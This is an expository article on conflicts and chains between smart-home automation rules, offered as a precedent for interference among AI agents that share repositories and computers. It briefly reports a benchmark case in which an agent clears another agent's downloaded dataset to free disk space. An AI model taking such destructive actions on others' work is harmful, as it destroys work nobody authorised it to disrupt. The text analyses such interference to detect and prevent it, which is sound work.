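# Conflicts and chains between smart-home rules as a precedent for interference among AI agents

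## Trigger-action rules, AI agents and the environments they share

A smart-home automation is a short rule that tells a device what to do when something happens, such as turning on the porch light at sunset. People install these rules one at a time, often ones written by strangers, and most are easy to understand. But rules in the same house can affect one another, and since about 2018 security researchers have built tools that look for harmful combinations before they cause harm. AI agents now share code, files and accounts much as these rules share a house, so this work may be a precedent for them.

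*Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) describes a house with two rules. One turns the heater on when somebody says "Alexa, trigger heater" to a voice assistant. The other opens the windows when the temperature exceeds 30 °C. Neither rule is dangerous alone, but together they can let in a burglar who gets the spoken command to the assistant, for example by shouting through the door. The heater comes on, the room warms past 30 °C, a sensor reports the temperature, and the windows open. The burglar doesn't have to pick a lock or hack a device, because the resident's own rules open the windows. Whether this works in a particular house depends on conditions such as the size of the heater and the weather, so a resident could live with the two rules for years without noticing the problem.

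### The parts of a rule

Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, write a rule as a triple, R = (T, C, A). The trigger T is an event the platform monitors for, such as the television turning on. The condition C is a set of constraints on sensor readings, the time or a value entered by the user, such as the room being above 30 °C. The action A is one or more commands to devices. The same thermometer can supply a trigger or a condition, but only the trigger starts the rule. The condition is a state that determines whether a triggered rule goes ahead. Many rules have no condition, including both rules in the burglar's house.

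Chi and colleagues divide the house in which the rules run into sensors, actuators (devices that can do something) and measurable features of the environment such as temperature, light, humidity and power consumption. An actuator can change what a sensor reports in two ways. It can change its own status, as when a switch reports that it is now on, or change the environment, as when a heater warms the air around a thermometer.

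Two platforms, Samsung's SmartThings and IFTTT, recur throughout this research. In SmartThings in 2018, a hub in the house connected the devices by short-range radio or WiFi, and a cloud service kept a software stand-in for each device. Outside developers wrote small programs, called SmartApps, that subscribed to events from these stand-ins and sent commands back to them. The resident installed the SmartApps from a phone and chose which devices each could use. IFTTT, short for "if this then that", is a web service that connects to email and social media as well as devices in the house. Each connected service publishes a list of triggers and actions, and a user joins one trigger to one or more actions to make an "applet". A snippet of filter code can add a condition.

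In 2019, Wang and colleagues compared eight platforms and found that SmartThings, IFTTT, openHAB and Microsoft Flow supported conditions in rules, but Zapier and Apple's HomeKit did not. Trigger-action rules appeal to users largely because they are simple. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which these rules could express about 80% of the automations that typical users wanted, and in which people who had never programmed learned to write them easily.

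### Explicit and implicit chains

A chain forms when one rule's action sets off another rule. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this happens.

In an explicit chain, the first rule's action and the second rule's trigger belong to the same service, and the action directly satisfies the trigger. Suppose one rule unlocks the door when a sensor detects motion, and another sends a text message when the door unlocks. The lock's service supplies both the action "unlock door" and the trigger "door unlocked", so anyone who reads both rules can see the link.

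An implicit chain runs through a shared medium or state. Temperature, for example, links the heater and window rules, although neither rule mentions the other's device and no service connects them. A program can find explicit chains just by matching actions to triggers within each service. To find implicit chains, it also needs someone to supply facts about the world, such as that heaters raise temperatures.

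Either way, the result is in effect a new rule that nobody wrote, which Chi and colleagues call a covert rule. Their example is an explicit chain that ends the same way as the burglar's. One rule turns on the television when a voice message arrives, so that a live show is playing when the resident gets home. Another opens the window when the television comes on, if the temperature is above 30 °C. So on a hot day, a message the resident sends on the way home opens a window while the house is empty.

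Many chains are welcome. The resident with the door lock may have set up the text message to find out whenever the door is unlocked, and Wang and colleagues think chaining is what makes the method powerful. They also concede that nobody has settled when an interaction between two rules is a vulnerability and when it is a feature. Even after a tool lists every chain in a house, someone still has to decide which ones are unwanted.

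Rules can also interfere without forming a chain. Huang, Chaki and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes*, describe a heating application that closes a window because the air conditioning is on, while a ventilation application opens the same window to freshen the air. Each application works as intended, but they require the window to be in opposite states.

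### Why least privilege does not prevent the problem

One natural defence is to limit permissions. Smart-home security research mostly took this approach before 2018, and reasonably so, because Fernandes and colleagues had shown that SmartThings let apps do more than their tasks required. The remedy for this is least privilege, which gives each rule only the permissions its own task needs.

Chi and colleagues argue that rules can interfere even under a strict version of this remedy, as the heater and the window show. Under least privilege, the heater rule may only receive one voice command and switch on one heater, and the window rule may only read the thermometer and open the windows. Removing any of these permissions would break a rule that the resident wants. Yet the spoken command still opens the windows, though neither rule has permission to open them by voice, because the heater warms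 the air and the higher thermometer reading triggers the window rule.

An inspector who checks apps one at a time will therefore also miss the problem, however carefully they read the code. Chi and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by publishing an app whose logic looks harmless, getting it past code review, and relying on another app in the house to complete the attack. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker could trick a resident into installing the missing rule. They exclude attackers who take full control of a device, arguing that those without advanced technical knowledge deserve attention too.

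Least privilege still helps, because tight permissions reduce the number of chains that can form. For example, a rule without permission to control the windows cannot be the last link in a chain that opens them. But tight permissions don't help identify the harmful chains among those that remain.

### The same problem in telephone networks

Telephone engineers ran into the same problems decades earlier. Computer-controlled switches arrived in the 1960s and allowed phone companies to add optional features to the basic call, as Zave (1999) recounts in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*. Different people could design and test each feature separately, but the features could clash when combined. Turner and Magill (2013), in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*, give the example of call forwarding on busy, which sends a call elsewhere when the line is in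 use, and call waiting, which lets the subscriber accept a second call during the first. If a subscriber has both and a call comes in mid-conversation, the network cannot apply both. Engineers named the problem feature interaction, a term that some smart-home researchers have since borrowed. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined the 28 possible pairs of eight ordinary features and found 37 specified interactions across 20 of the pairs. The control software usually dealt with an ambiguity by deactivating one feature while the other was active, and callers had to learn which features excluded each other. Zave also describes a loop in which an office number forwards to a mobility service, which forwards each call to wherever the worker is. When the worker is at their desk, the call keeps passing between the two. She adds that some interactions are helpful, a point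 she thinks most of the literature overlooks.

### AI agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that read or change outside systems. In a tool call, the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result is returned to the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. An agent tidying a disk might first request a list of the largest files and, after receiving it, request the deletion of one of them. An agent acts on the outside world only through such requests, so the tool call is the nearest counterpart to a rule's action.

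GitHub, a site where programmers keep shared code in repositories, has a product called Agentic Workflows that resembles trigger-action rules. It starts an AI agent when a specified event occurs in a repository. The header of a workflow file sets the trigger, the permissions and the kinds of change the agent may make, and the body contains an instruction in plain language. In an example from GitHub's *About Workflows*, the trigger is a newly opened issue (a bug report or request), and the agent may read everything in the repository but write only a comment. GitHub contrasts such workflows with "traditional automation with fixed if-then rules". The trigger still works much like the "if" in those rules, but a written instruction replaces the fixed "then", and the model interprets that instruction each time the workflow runs.

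GitHub applies the principle of least privilege by giving these agents read-only access by default and routing their changes through a short list of declared outputs. The product became generally available in November 2026. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so much of the security depends on how each team configures each workflow.

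### Overlapping permissions

Two agents have overlapping permissions when each may read or change some of the same things. This is common in code repositories. GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* (2026) describes a team building and running more than 100 agentic workflows in a single repository. Some sorted incoming issues, others diagnosed failed tests or kept the documentation current, and a few monitored the other workflows. The team admits that this is extreme, but running a handful of agents is now quite ordinary. GitHub's *Pick your agent* announces that customers can run GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in the same repository and assign all of them to the same task. Cinnamon (2026), in *GitHub Copilot app for Beginners*, teaches newcomers to run several agents at once. Outside code, *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes agents from different vendors whose actions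 reach the same contacts, calendars, payment workflows and system settings.

Agents in a repository can form explicit chains just as rules do. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the example of a workflow that adds a label to each new issue. If the workflow uses a personal access token, a credential belonging to a user, the new label starts every other workflow triggered by an added label. The label starts nothing if the workflow uses the repository's built-in token, which GitHub designed to stop workflows from accidentally setting each other off endlessly. GitHub allows a few exceptions, such as runs that wait for a person's approval. The restriction blocks useful chains along with harmful ones, and a team that switches to a different credential to allow the useful ones loses this protection.

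Implicit chains also have a counterpart among AI agents. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents on one computer. The first has just finished downloading a large dataset. The second needs to install a package, finds the disk full, and clears the Downloads folder, so the first must download everything again. The agents interact through disk space, as the smart-home rules did through temperature. The second agent had the privileges to delete those files but, as Xie and colleagues observe of such cases, an agent cannot tell from its privileges whose work is at stake or whether anyone has authorised its disruption. Feature interaction also occurs among agents in mobile networks. In a simulated network in *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), a shared cap on radio capacity remained stable with one agent, but two agents without an arbiter destabilised it, and did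 so again when the load returned.

Some of these collisions happened between human programmers long before AI agents existed. *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026) describes one developer changing an API, the interface through which other programs use a piece of software, while another writes code for the old version. The fault may stay hidden until somebody combines their work.

Least privilege also has the same limits for AI agents as for smart-home rules. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) considers two agents that each stay within their permissions but together violate an organisation-wide constraint. The violation would not be visible in a log of either agent's actions alone.

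The difficulty looks familiar, which raises the question of whether methods that find clashes between rules can also find them between agents. These methods work because each rule specifies its trigger, condition and action, so a program can compare two rules, or follow a chain of twenty, before any of them runs. An agent's configuration specifies when the agent starts and what it may access, but not what it will do.

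## The kinds of interference between two rules

A rule changes the house only through its action, which can affect another rule's trigger, condition or action. Chi and colleagues classify interference by which of these parts the action affects. For two rules, R₁ = (T₁, C₁, A₁) and R₂ = (T₂, C₂, A₂), from the same app or different apps, they list seven ways in which A₁ can interfere with R₂.

### Seven categories

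Two of the seven kinds concern actions. In an actuator race, two rules send opposite commands to one device at the same time. The rules share a trigger (T₁ = T₂), their conditions can both be true at once (C₁ ∩ C₂ ≠ ∅), and their actions contradict each other (A₁ = ¬A₂). Suppose both rules start when the television comes on, and one opens the window if the room is above 30 °C while the other closes it if it is raining. They conflict only when the room is that hot and it is raining. When Chi and colleagues ran this pair on SmartThings, the window's switch sometimes only turned on, sometimes only turned off, and sometimes did both, in either order.

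In a goal conflict, two devices have opposing effects. For example, one rule turns on a heater, and another opens a window when the room is too dark, letting the heat out. In symbols, the circumstances of the two rules overlap, (T₁ ∪ C₁) ∩ (T₂ ∪ C₂) ≠ ∅, and their goals are opposed, G(A₁) = ¬G(A₂). The rules needn't start together, since the heater may have been running for hours before the window opens.

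Three categories concern triggers. Covert triggering is the basic chain, in which R₁'s action satisfies R₂'s trigger (A₁ ↦ T₂) and both rules' conditions can hold at once (C₁ ∩ C₂ ≠ ∅). For example, one rule might turn off the light when nobody has moved for a while, and the darker room might trigger a second rule that opens the curtain in the daytime. This could leave someone asleep on the sofa visible from the street.

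Self disabling is covert triggering in which the second rule undoes the first rule's action (A₂ = ¬A₁). For example, one rule turns on an air conditioner when somebody arrives at the front door on a hot day. The power it draws pushes the energy meter's reading over a limit, and the second rule then turns the air conditioner off.

In loop triggering, two rules with opposite actions trigger each other (A₁ ↦ T₂ and A₂ ↦ T₁), and their conditions can hold at the same time. For example, one rule turns the lights on when the room is darker than 30 lux, and another turns them off when it is brighter than 50 lux. If the lamps raise the room from below 30 lux to above 50, they flash on and off continuously. Chi and colleagues warn that this could damage the lamps and cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

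In the last two categories, R₂ has its own trigger, but R₁'s action affects whether R₂'s condition is met. With an enabling condition (A₁ ⇒ C₂), the action makes some or all of R₂'s condition true. Suppose a resident writes a rule for the summer that opens the bedroom window at 8 am if the room is above 25 °C. Another rule that runs the heater overnight could make that condition true in January. With a disabling condition (A₁ ⇏ C₂), the action makes some of R₂'s condition false. In an example from Chi and colleagues, a rule that detects break-ins checks a floor lamp as part of its condition, and another rule turns that lamp off to save energy when the home goes into sleep mode. The break-in rule can then miss a burglar. Nothing visible happens when a rule fails to run, so the resident may learn of the problem only after a break-in.

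### Faults as paths through a graph

Wang and colleagues first represent all the rules in a house as a graph, with a point for every trigger, condition and action, and an arrow wherever one leads to another. Each condition is either on or off, and some arrows change its state. To see what an event can cause, one follows the arrows from its trigger, passing through triggers and actions but stopping at any condition that is off. Each route is a path, and each of the six classes of fault is defined by which paths exist.

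In the table below, t, c and a are the trigger, condition and action of a rule the resident wants, a′ is the opposite of a, aᵢ is another rule's action, and p is a path.

| Class | Definition | Nearest of the seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Condition bypass | some p contains t and a but not c | none |
| Condition block | on every p, activating aᵢ turns c off | disabling condition |
| Action revert | on some p, activating a leads to a′ | self disabling |
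| Action conflict | p₁ contains t and a, p₂ contains t and a′, and p₁ ⊄ p₂ | actuator race |
| Action loop | on some p, activating a leads back to a | loop triggering |
| Action duplicate | p₁ and p₂ both contain a, and p₁ ≠ p₂ | none |

Four of the classes largely match categories from the first list, but their definitions differ in important ways. An action revert can pass through any number of rules before it reaches the opposite action, whereas self disabling involves two. In an action conflict, the requirement p₁ ⊄ p₂ excludes cases in which a′ follows a, because the order is then certain and the result is a revert. Wang and colleagues define the conflict for a single trigger for simplicity, but note that rules with different triggers can conflict too. For example, if one rule unlocks the door when it detects motion and another locks it every day at 11 pm, the door may end up locked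 or unlocked when somebody moves at 11 pm.

The two definitions of a loop also differ. Wang and colleagues require only that an action lead back to itself. In their example, turning on the bedroom light turns off the living-room light, and turning off the living-room light while nobody is home turns on the bedroom light. On a platform that reports only changes of state, this loop would stop after one round because the bedroom light is already on. Chi and colleagues require the two actions to contradict each other, so that each command has something to change. This excludes loops like the one in the example, but also longer loops, which Wang and colleagues include.

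Condition bypass is a new kind of interference, in which one rule allows an action under weaker conditions than another rule requires. For example, a resident might write a rule that opens the windows above 30 °C, but only between 8 am and 6 pm and when somebody is home. If another rule opens the windows above 30 °C with no further conditions, they can still open at night or when nobody is home. The two rules never contradict or trigger each other, so none of the seven categories describes them.

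Action duplicate is also new, and again the rules agree. Two rules that both turn on a light do no harm, but two that both inject a dose of medicine or make a payment can. Condition block covers a familiar case and a new one. In the familiar case, one rule disarms the security system just when another requires it to be armed. In the new case, a rule sends a notification about motion at the door when the system is armed, but no rule ever arms it. The fault is a missing rule, not interference from a second one, and it disappears if the resident arms the system by hand.

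Unlike the first list, the six classes don't include goal conflicts, and they don't treat covert triggering or an enabled condition as a fault in itself. In the graph, these last two are just arrows that make up paths. A chain is a fault only if it ends in one of the six ways, so a message that opens a window in an empty house would not count unless, for example, it bypassed a condition on another rule.

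### What changes when rules take time

None of these patterns includes how long anything takes. Yu and Liu (2021) point out in *TAPInspector* that most earlier analyses assumed rules ran instantly and one at a time, and they identify three reasons why real rules don't. First, there may be a delay between trigger and action, either because a resident asks for one ("turn off the light after one minute") or because the platform causes it. IFTTT usually took a minute or two to notice an event, and sometimes as long as 15 minutes. Second, some actions, such as uploading a video, take a while to finish. Third, temperature and humidity change slowly, while a light's brightness changes at once.

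Yu and Liu account for delay by splitting a rule's condition in two. The platform checks one part when the trigger occurs and the other just before the action, after a latency l. Other rules can act during that delay, which led Yu and Liu to identify nine new types of interference.

The first kind arises because some quantities, such as temperature, change slowly. Suppose a heater comes on below 10 °C and goes off above 26 °C, and another rule opens the window above 20 °C. The room reaches 20 °C first, the window opens, cold air comes in, and the heater keeps running because the room never reaches 26 °C. An analysis that ignores time would miss this, because it would treat the heater as triggering the window rule and the shut-off rule at once, leaving the house in a safe state. *TAPFixer* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements of devices in a few homes with published figures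 to estimate that a heater takes 10 to 15 minutes to warm a room by one degree, so the window would open about two hours after the heater comes on. It also estimates that an open window can cool a room about as fast as a heater warms it, so the two could stay in balance indefinitely.

Three more types concern actions that arrive late or get cut short:

- In disordered action scheduling, two rules with the same trigger should act in a set order. One turns on a light when it detects motion, and the other turns it off a minute later. If the platform delays the first command by more than a minute, the light stays on.
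- Action overriding is similar, but the rules have different triggers. In one example, a curling iron is due to come on some time after the resident gets home. If the resident leaves again within ten minutes, the delayed command turns the iron on in an empty house.
- Action breaking interrupts something in progress. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that runs a fan for 15 minutes at noon and another that runs it for 15 minutes when carbon dioxide is high. If the air turns bad at 12:10, the noon rule will switch the fan off at 12:15, ten minutes too soon.

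In another four types, a delay changes whether a condition holds when the platform checks it. In two of them, which Yu and Liu call condition dynamic blocking, a second rule starts while the first is waiting to act and makes the first rule's condition false. The second rule is triggered either by a slowly changing quantity reaching its threshold or by an unrelated event, such as somebody coming home. The other two, called scheduled condition blocking, affect rules that should run in order. In a garden, for example, one rule starts the sprinklers when humidity drops below 38%, and another turns them off two minutes later if they are on. If the first rule runs more than two minutes late, the sprinklers are still off when the platform checks the second rule's condition, so the second rule does nothing. The first rule then starts the sprinklers, and no rule stops them.

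The ninth type, device disabling, depends more on wiring than on timing. A rule that switches off an outlet also disables whatever the outlet powers. If a resident applies an energy-saving rule to the wrong outlet, the rule could cut power to the valve that supplies the fire sprinklers.

Some of these types of interference occur only in unusual circumstances. At the rates that Yu and colleagues estimate, a heater would take 40 minutes or more to warm a room from 20 °C to 24 °C while another rule waits. A slow platform alone would not cause such a long wait, but a resident could by programming an hour's delay. Disordered scheduling needs a lag of only about a minute, which was normal on IFTTT.

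An attacker can also create delays. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) describes earlier work in which delayed messages made smart-home rules interfere. In many cases, the attack required only Wi-Fi jamming. The paper distinguishes spurious execution, in which a rule runs when it should not, from disabled execution, in which a rule fails to run when it should.

Time produces many new faults, but they fit the same categories. Yu and colleagues keep interference with triggers, conditions and actions as three basic patterns and add five that depend on time. In two of the five, one rule interferes with another's trigger or condition through a quantity that changes slowly. They class the other three, the disordered, overriding and broken actions, as interference with actions.

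### Different names for the same conflict

These papers don't share a terminology. Yu and Liu worked on both *TAPInspector* and *TAPFixer*, and both papers number their types from V1, but V5 is a blocked condition in the first and a disordered action in the second. *A conflicts’ classification for IoT-based services*, a survey that defines twelve types, lists some of the alternative names. It calls a loop a rule dependency conflict, while other researchers have called it a looping interaction or a failure of confluence.

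Huang and colleagues tried to bring order by sorting 30 papers into five types, according to what the two rules share:

- An actuation conflict turns the same device on and off.
- A preference conflict gives the same device different settings, such as 20 °C and 25 °C.
- In a state impact conflict, the state of one device triggers or disables another rule. Opening the front door turns on a light, for example, and the light turns off a camera.
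- In a direct environment impact conflict, the link is a physical quantity, as when a humidifier sets off a dehumidifier.
- In an indirect environment impact conflict, two devices affect the same quantity, as when an air conditioner runs beside an open window.

These categories divide the cases differently from the earlier ones. Chi and colleagues count contradictory settings as an actuator race, so they have no separate category for preference conflicts. They also group a chain through a switch with a chain through the air, whereas the survey separates them. The indirect type resembles a goal conflict but is broader, because its formula requires only that both devices affect the same quantity, as two heaters warming one room would.

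The survey classifies the same kind of interference inconsistently. All three papers discussed above describe a rule that makes another rule's condition false. Huang and colleagues classify this as state impact for Chi and colleagues' paper and as actuation conflict for Yu and Liu's, but say that their taxonomy does not capture it for Wang and colleagues' paper. They probably chose actuation conflict because, in Yu and Liu's example, one rule starts a watering system and the other stops it. Those two rules send opposite commands to one device, so the example fits either type.

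This matters when surveys score tools by how many types they cover. *A conflicts' classification for IoT-based services* scores the seven categories of Chi and colleagues at 20% coverage and the six classes of Wang and colleagues at 25%. But its own list includes leaks of private information and breaches of a building administrator's policies, which neither group set out to classify. One of these policy types, the joint-behaviour conflict, is a real addition. For example, one user's rule opens a window and another's turns on the air conditioning, and together they break a policy against doing both at once.

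### Feature or fault

Chi and colleagues call every interaction they find a threat, even if the resident wants it. They consider telling wanted interactions from unwanted ones "probably a non-computable problem", so their tool describes each interaction to the resident, who decides whether to keep the new app. They don't prove that the problem is non-computable, and the obstacle may simply be that the rules don't include what the resident wants.

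A program that looks only at the logical form of two rules can't always tell whether the resident made a mistake. *A conflicts’ classification for IoT-based services* gives two pairs of rules that show this. In the first, one rule turns on the air conditioner at 30 °C or above and the other turns it on below 30 °C, so it never stops. The resident presumably didn't intend that. In the second, one rule turns on a security camera when the resident is out and the other turns it on when the resident is home. The camera never stops either, but the resident may want it always on. The two pairs have the same logical form, with opposite conditions and the same action.

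Two rules can directly contradict each other on purpose. If one rule turns a light on at motion and another turns it off a minute later, they have the same trigger and opposite actions, and together they make a timer. Yu and Liu model the delay, so they report this pair only if the commands might arrive in the wrong order. *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015) goes further and treats contradictions as a convenient way to write exceptions. A resident might write one rule for ordinary nights and another for nights with guests, and leave the system to choose which one applies. A tool that reports every contradiction as an error would take this convenience away.

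The missing information would be easier to obtain if residents stated their goals. Building automation may be moving that way. *SmartIntent* (2026) describes a shift from commands for particular devices to descriptions of the outcome a user wants. Most existing rules don't state a goal, so a tool has to prompt the resident for it or guess.

Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, describe a tool, IoTSeer, that guesses whether each physical link between a device and a rule is intended. It first looks for an activity in the app's description. If an app is described as opening the windows "when you are cooking", the tool labels heat from the oven as intended and heat from unrelated devices as unintended. If the description mentions no activity, the tool goes by the type of sensor. People generally use motion and sound sensors to detect other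 people, so it labels any device's effect on those sensors as unintended. For temperature, humidity, smoke and light, it labels every device's effect as intended, on the assumption that a rule should respond to the level in the room, whatever caused it. Residents can change the labels.

The guess works well for one of their examples. A resident installs a rule that unlocks the patio door when a sensor detects motion, intending it for their own arrival. A robot vacuum starts cleaning after everyone has left, the sensor detects it, and the door unlocks. A list of forbidden device states might miss this, but the labels mark it as unintended. IoTSeer also adds up the effects of different devices, since an air conditioner and a clothes dryer might each be too quiet to set off a sound alarm but loud enough together.

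The guess works less well for the burglar who shouts at the voice assistant. The window rule depends on temperature, so IoTSeer labels the heater's effect on it as intended by default, but few residents would install a heater to open their windows. Because intended links can also be dangerous, Ozmen and colleagues add a second set of policies that apply regardless of the labels. One requires the windows to be closed whenever the home is in away mode. This policy would catch the burglar's chain while the house is empty, but it would also flag a resident's rule that leaves a window open for the cat.

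## What pairwise and transitive analysis can and cannot prove

Tools that search for these interactions generally convert each app into explicit rules, compare the rules two at a time, draw an arrow from each rule to any rule it can trigger, and follow the arrows to find chains. Pairwise analysis stops after comparing pairs, while transitive analysis continues to the chains. Some tools also model the whole house and explore the states it can reach.

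### Getting the rules out of an app

A resident who installs a SmartApp sees its description but not its rules. HomeGuard, the tool that Chi and colleagues built for SmartThings, recovers the rules from the source code by symbolic execution. In an ordinary run, a program reads a temperature, such as 31 °C, and takes one branch at each "if". In a symbolic run, the temperature is a letter, t, and the analysis follows both branches, recording what must be true of t on each. HomeGuard starts where an app subscribes to an event and follows every path that ends in a command. The event becomes the rule's trigger, the tests along the path become its condition, and the command becomes its action.

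One of their test apps opens the window when the television comes on in a hot room. HomeGuard extracts this rule from it:

- Trigger: tv1.switch = on
- Condition: t = tSensor.temperature, threshold1 = 30, t > threshold1, window1.switch = off
- Action: window1 → on

The last part of the condition, that the window must be closed, comes from a line of code that a short description of the app would probably leave out.

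Earlier tools logged an app's commands as it ran, so they found only rules that had already run, and a rule for break-ins might not run for years. Symbolic execution can find rules that haven't run. It often fails on large programs because the number of paths multiplies with every branch, but SmartApps are short enough to avoid this problem. Chi and colleagues still had to describe by hand what 173 of SmartThings' own functions do, because those functions were closed-source.

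An app's code also doesn't show which window the resident picked or what threshold they typed in. Two apps that each command "window1" may control windows in different rooms. HomeGuard therefore adds a few lines to each app that send device identifiers and the resident's settings to the resident's phone at installation. It can still miss rules, because some apps only pass on commands from an outside website, so their code doesn't contain the automation, and because a developer can change an app after HomeGuard has checked it.

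### Comparing two rules

When a resident installs an app or changes its settings, HomeGuard compares its rules with the rules already in the house. To find an actuator race, it first looks for two rules that send contradictory commands to one device. It then combines their triggers and conditions and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy every constraint. For the two television rules that send opposite commands to a window, the constraints are that the television has come on, t > 30 and it is raining. Turning on the television on a rainy day at 31 °C satisfies all three, so the race is possible, and the solution also describes when it would happen. If the second rule closed the window only below 10 °C, no temperature would satisfy both t > 30 and t < 10, and HomeGuard would drop the pair.

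In a goal conflict, the two rules control different devices, so HomeGuard uses a table showing whether each command raises, lowers or doesn't affect quantities such as temperature, light, humidity and noise. Two rules become candidates if one raises a quantity that the other lowers, and the solver then checks whether their circumstances overlap.

HomeGuard checks whether each rule can trigger the other, through either an explicit or an implicit chain. If one can, and the two rules' conditions are compatible, HomeGuard records a triggering pair. It can then identify two other categories without more solving. A triggering pair with contradictory commands is self-disabling, and such a pair is also a loop if each rule triggers the other.

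To check whether one rule interferes with another's condition, HomeGuard writes the first rule's effect as a constraint and uses a solver to combine it with the second rule's condition. If the first rule sets a thermostat to 24 °C, the constraint is tSensor.temperature ≥ 24. A condition of "above 22 °C" is compatible with that constraint, so the first rule may enable the second. A condition of "below 20 °C" is incompatible, so the first rule disables the second.

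When the solver finds no solution, it proves that the two rules cannot interfere in that way, but only for the constraints it received. For example, a window may open before a heater reaches its shut-off temperature and keep it from ever getting there. Whether this happens depends on how fast the room warms, but HomeGuard's table records only the direction of each effect.

### Following the chains

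A resident can reasonably accept every pair of rules in a chain and still be harmed by the chain. Consider a constructed example, a house in a cool climate where the living room never exceeds 28 °C without heating. It has three rules:

1. When the voice assistant hears "heat on", turn on the heater.
2. When the living room exceeds 28 °C, open the window.
3. When the window opens, turn off the burglar alarm.

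The resident added the third rule because a curtain blowing at the open window kept setting off the motion alarm. Now suppose a burglar shouts "heat on" through the door while the resident is out.

| Rules in the house | What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The room warms and the window opens | The alarm detects anyone who climbs in |
| 1 and 3 | The room warms | The window stays shut and the alarm stays on |
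| 2 and 3 | Nothing, because no rule turns on the heater | The window stays shut and the alarm stays on |
| 1, 2 and 3 | The room warms, the window opens and the alarm goes off duty | The burglar climbs in undetected |

Transitive analysis finds this chain by following the links between rules. Rule 1 can trigger rule 2 by changing the temperature, and rule 2 can trigger rule 3 by opening the window. A search from rule 1 therefore lists everything the spoken command can eventually cause, including an open window and a disabled alarm. The search also needs a policy against that combination in an empty house, since each action is acceptable on some occasions.

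HomeGuard builds such chains out of pairs. Residents may keep an app despite a warning, so HomeGuard stores the pairs they have accepted in a list called Allowed. When a new rule interferes with an old one, it searches this list for longer chains that the new pair would complete. If the resident accepted rules 1 and 2 in January and adds rule 3 in June, the search connects the disabled alarm to the spoken command.

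Alhanahnah, Stevens and colleagues define the arrows between rules formally in *IOTCOM*. Rule B is a descendant of rule A if their conditions are compatible and A's action either matches B's trigger in device, attribute and value or changes a physical quantity that the sensor in B's trigger measures. Two rules are siblings if one event can trigger both. With these definitions, their tool can find contradictory actions at the ends of two chains that began with the same event, even when the last rules have unrelated triggers.

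Descendants are defined by comparing the conditions of two rules at a time, as HomeGuard does, which can produce chains that never happen. Suppose the first rule runs only in home mode, the second in any mode and the third only in away mode. Each adjacent pair is compatible, but the whole chain cannot run unless somebody changes the mode partway. A search that only joins compatible pairs would still report it. To exclude it, a tool has to give the solver the conditions of all three rules together, along with the time when each one applies.

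### When rules must stop, and when order cannot matter

Database researchers studied chains and conflicts between rules well before smart homes existed. Some databases run rules automatically when data changes, and these rules can trigger each other. In 1992, Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein published ways to check in advance whether a set of such rules always stops running and whether the order in which they run affects the result. *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* (Baralis and Widom, 1994) made both checks more precise.

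The check for stopping uses a graph with an arrow from one rule to another if the first rule's action may produce new data that satisfies the second rule's condition. An arrow from a rule back to itself counts as a cycle. If the graph has no cycles, the rules must stop, whatever data they start with, because a path through a finite number of rules has to end if it can't revisit a rule.

In Baralis and Widom's bank example, one rule cuts the interest rate to 0% on any account with a balance under 500, and another raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules read and change interest rates, so the 1992 method could not rule out that they trigger each other forever. Baralis and Widom trace how each rule's action affects the other's condition. Raising a rate to 2% can give the first rule a new account to cut, so the second rule can trigger the first. Cutting a rate to 0% can never produce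 a rate between 1% and 2%, so the first rule cannot trigger the second, and there is no cycle.

The guarantee works in one direction only, since rules whose graph has a cycle may still always stop. Suppose a rule dims a lamp by 10 percentage points whenever its brightness changes, as long as the lamp is above 20%. The rule has an arrow to itself in the graph, but starting from full brightness it stops after eight rounds. *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* presents a method for recognising cycles that can repeat only a limited number of times and removing them from the graph. Other cycles depend on what the user does. Wang and colleagues found one IFTTT applet that phones the user whenever their calendar receives an appointment, and another that adds an appointment whenever they miss a call. The cycle continues only as long as the user doesn't answer.

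*Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* shows that, for one rule language, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary set of rules stops on every possible database. A tool for a language this powerful therefore has to leave some cases unresolved, and a conservative tool treats those cases as possible loops.

The check for order asks whether pairs of rules commute, meaning that running them in either order leaves the database in the same state. Two different rules commute if both of the following hold in both directions:

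- Neither rule's action can affect the other's condition, either by supplying data that satisfies it or by taking such data away.
- Neither rule's action can change the effect of the other's action.

If every pair of rules in a set commutes, the set has only one possible final state from any starting state. Checking pairs is enough to prove this because any order of running the rules can be turned into any other by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and no swap changes the result. If, in addition, no rule can activate itself, the rules must also stop, because commuting rules never activate each other.

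Two rules can pass the test even if they change the same kind of data. A third rule at the bank raises interest rates for some San Francisco customers with more than 5,000 in their accounts. It commutes with the rule for balances under 500, because no account can meet both conditions. Some pairs fail the test but do no harm. Cutting an account's rate to 0% can stop it from meeting the condition of the rule that raises rates to 2%, so those two rules fail. Yet an account with a balance of 300 and a rate of 1.5% ends at 0% whichever rule runs first.

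Both guarantees assume that the database runs one rule at a time and that nothing else changes the data until the rules have finished. In a house, commands can arrive late or overlap, and the weather and the residents keep causing new events. *An algebraic approach to static analysis of active database rules* (Baralis and Widom, 2000) extended the analysis to rules with triggers like those in smart homes, but a guarantee that rules stop still means only that they cannot keep triggering each other forever.

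### Exploring the states of a whole house

A directed graph shows which rules can trigger each other, but not the state of the house when they do. Model checking adds this information. A model checker takes a description of a system and searches the states the system can reach for one that breaks a stated requirement.

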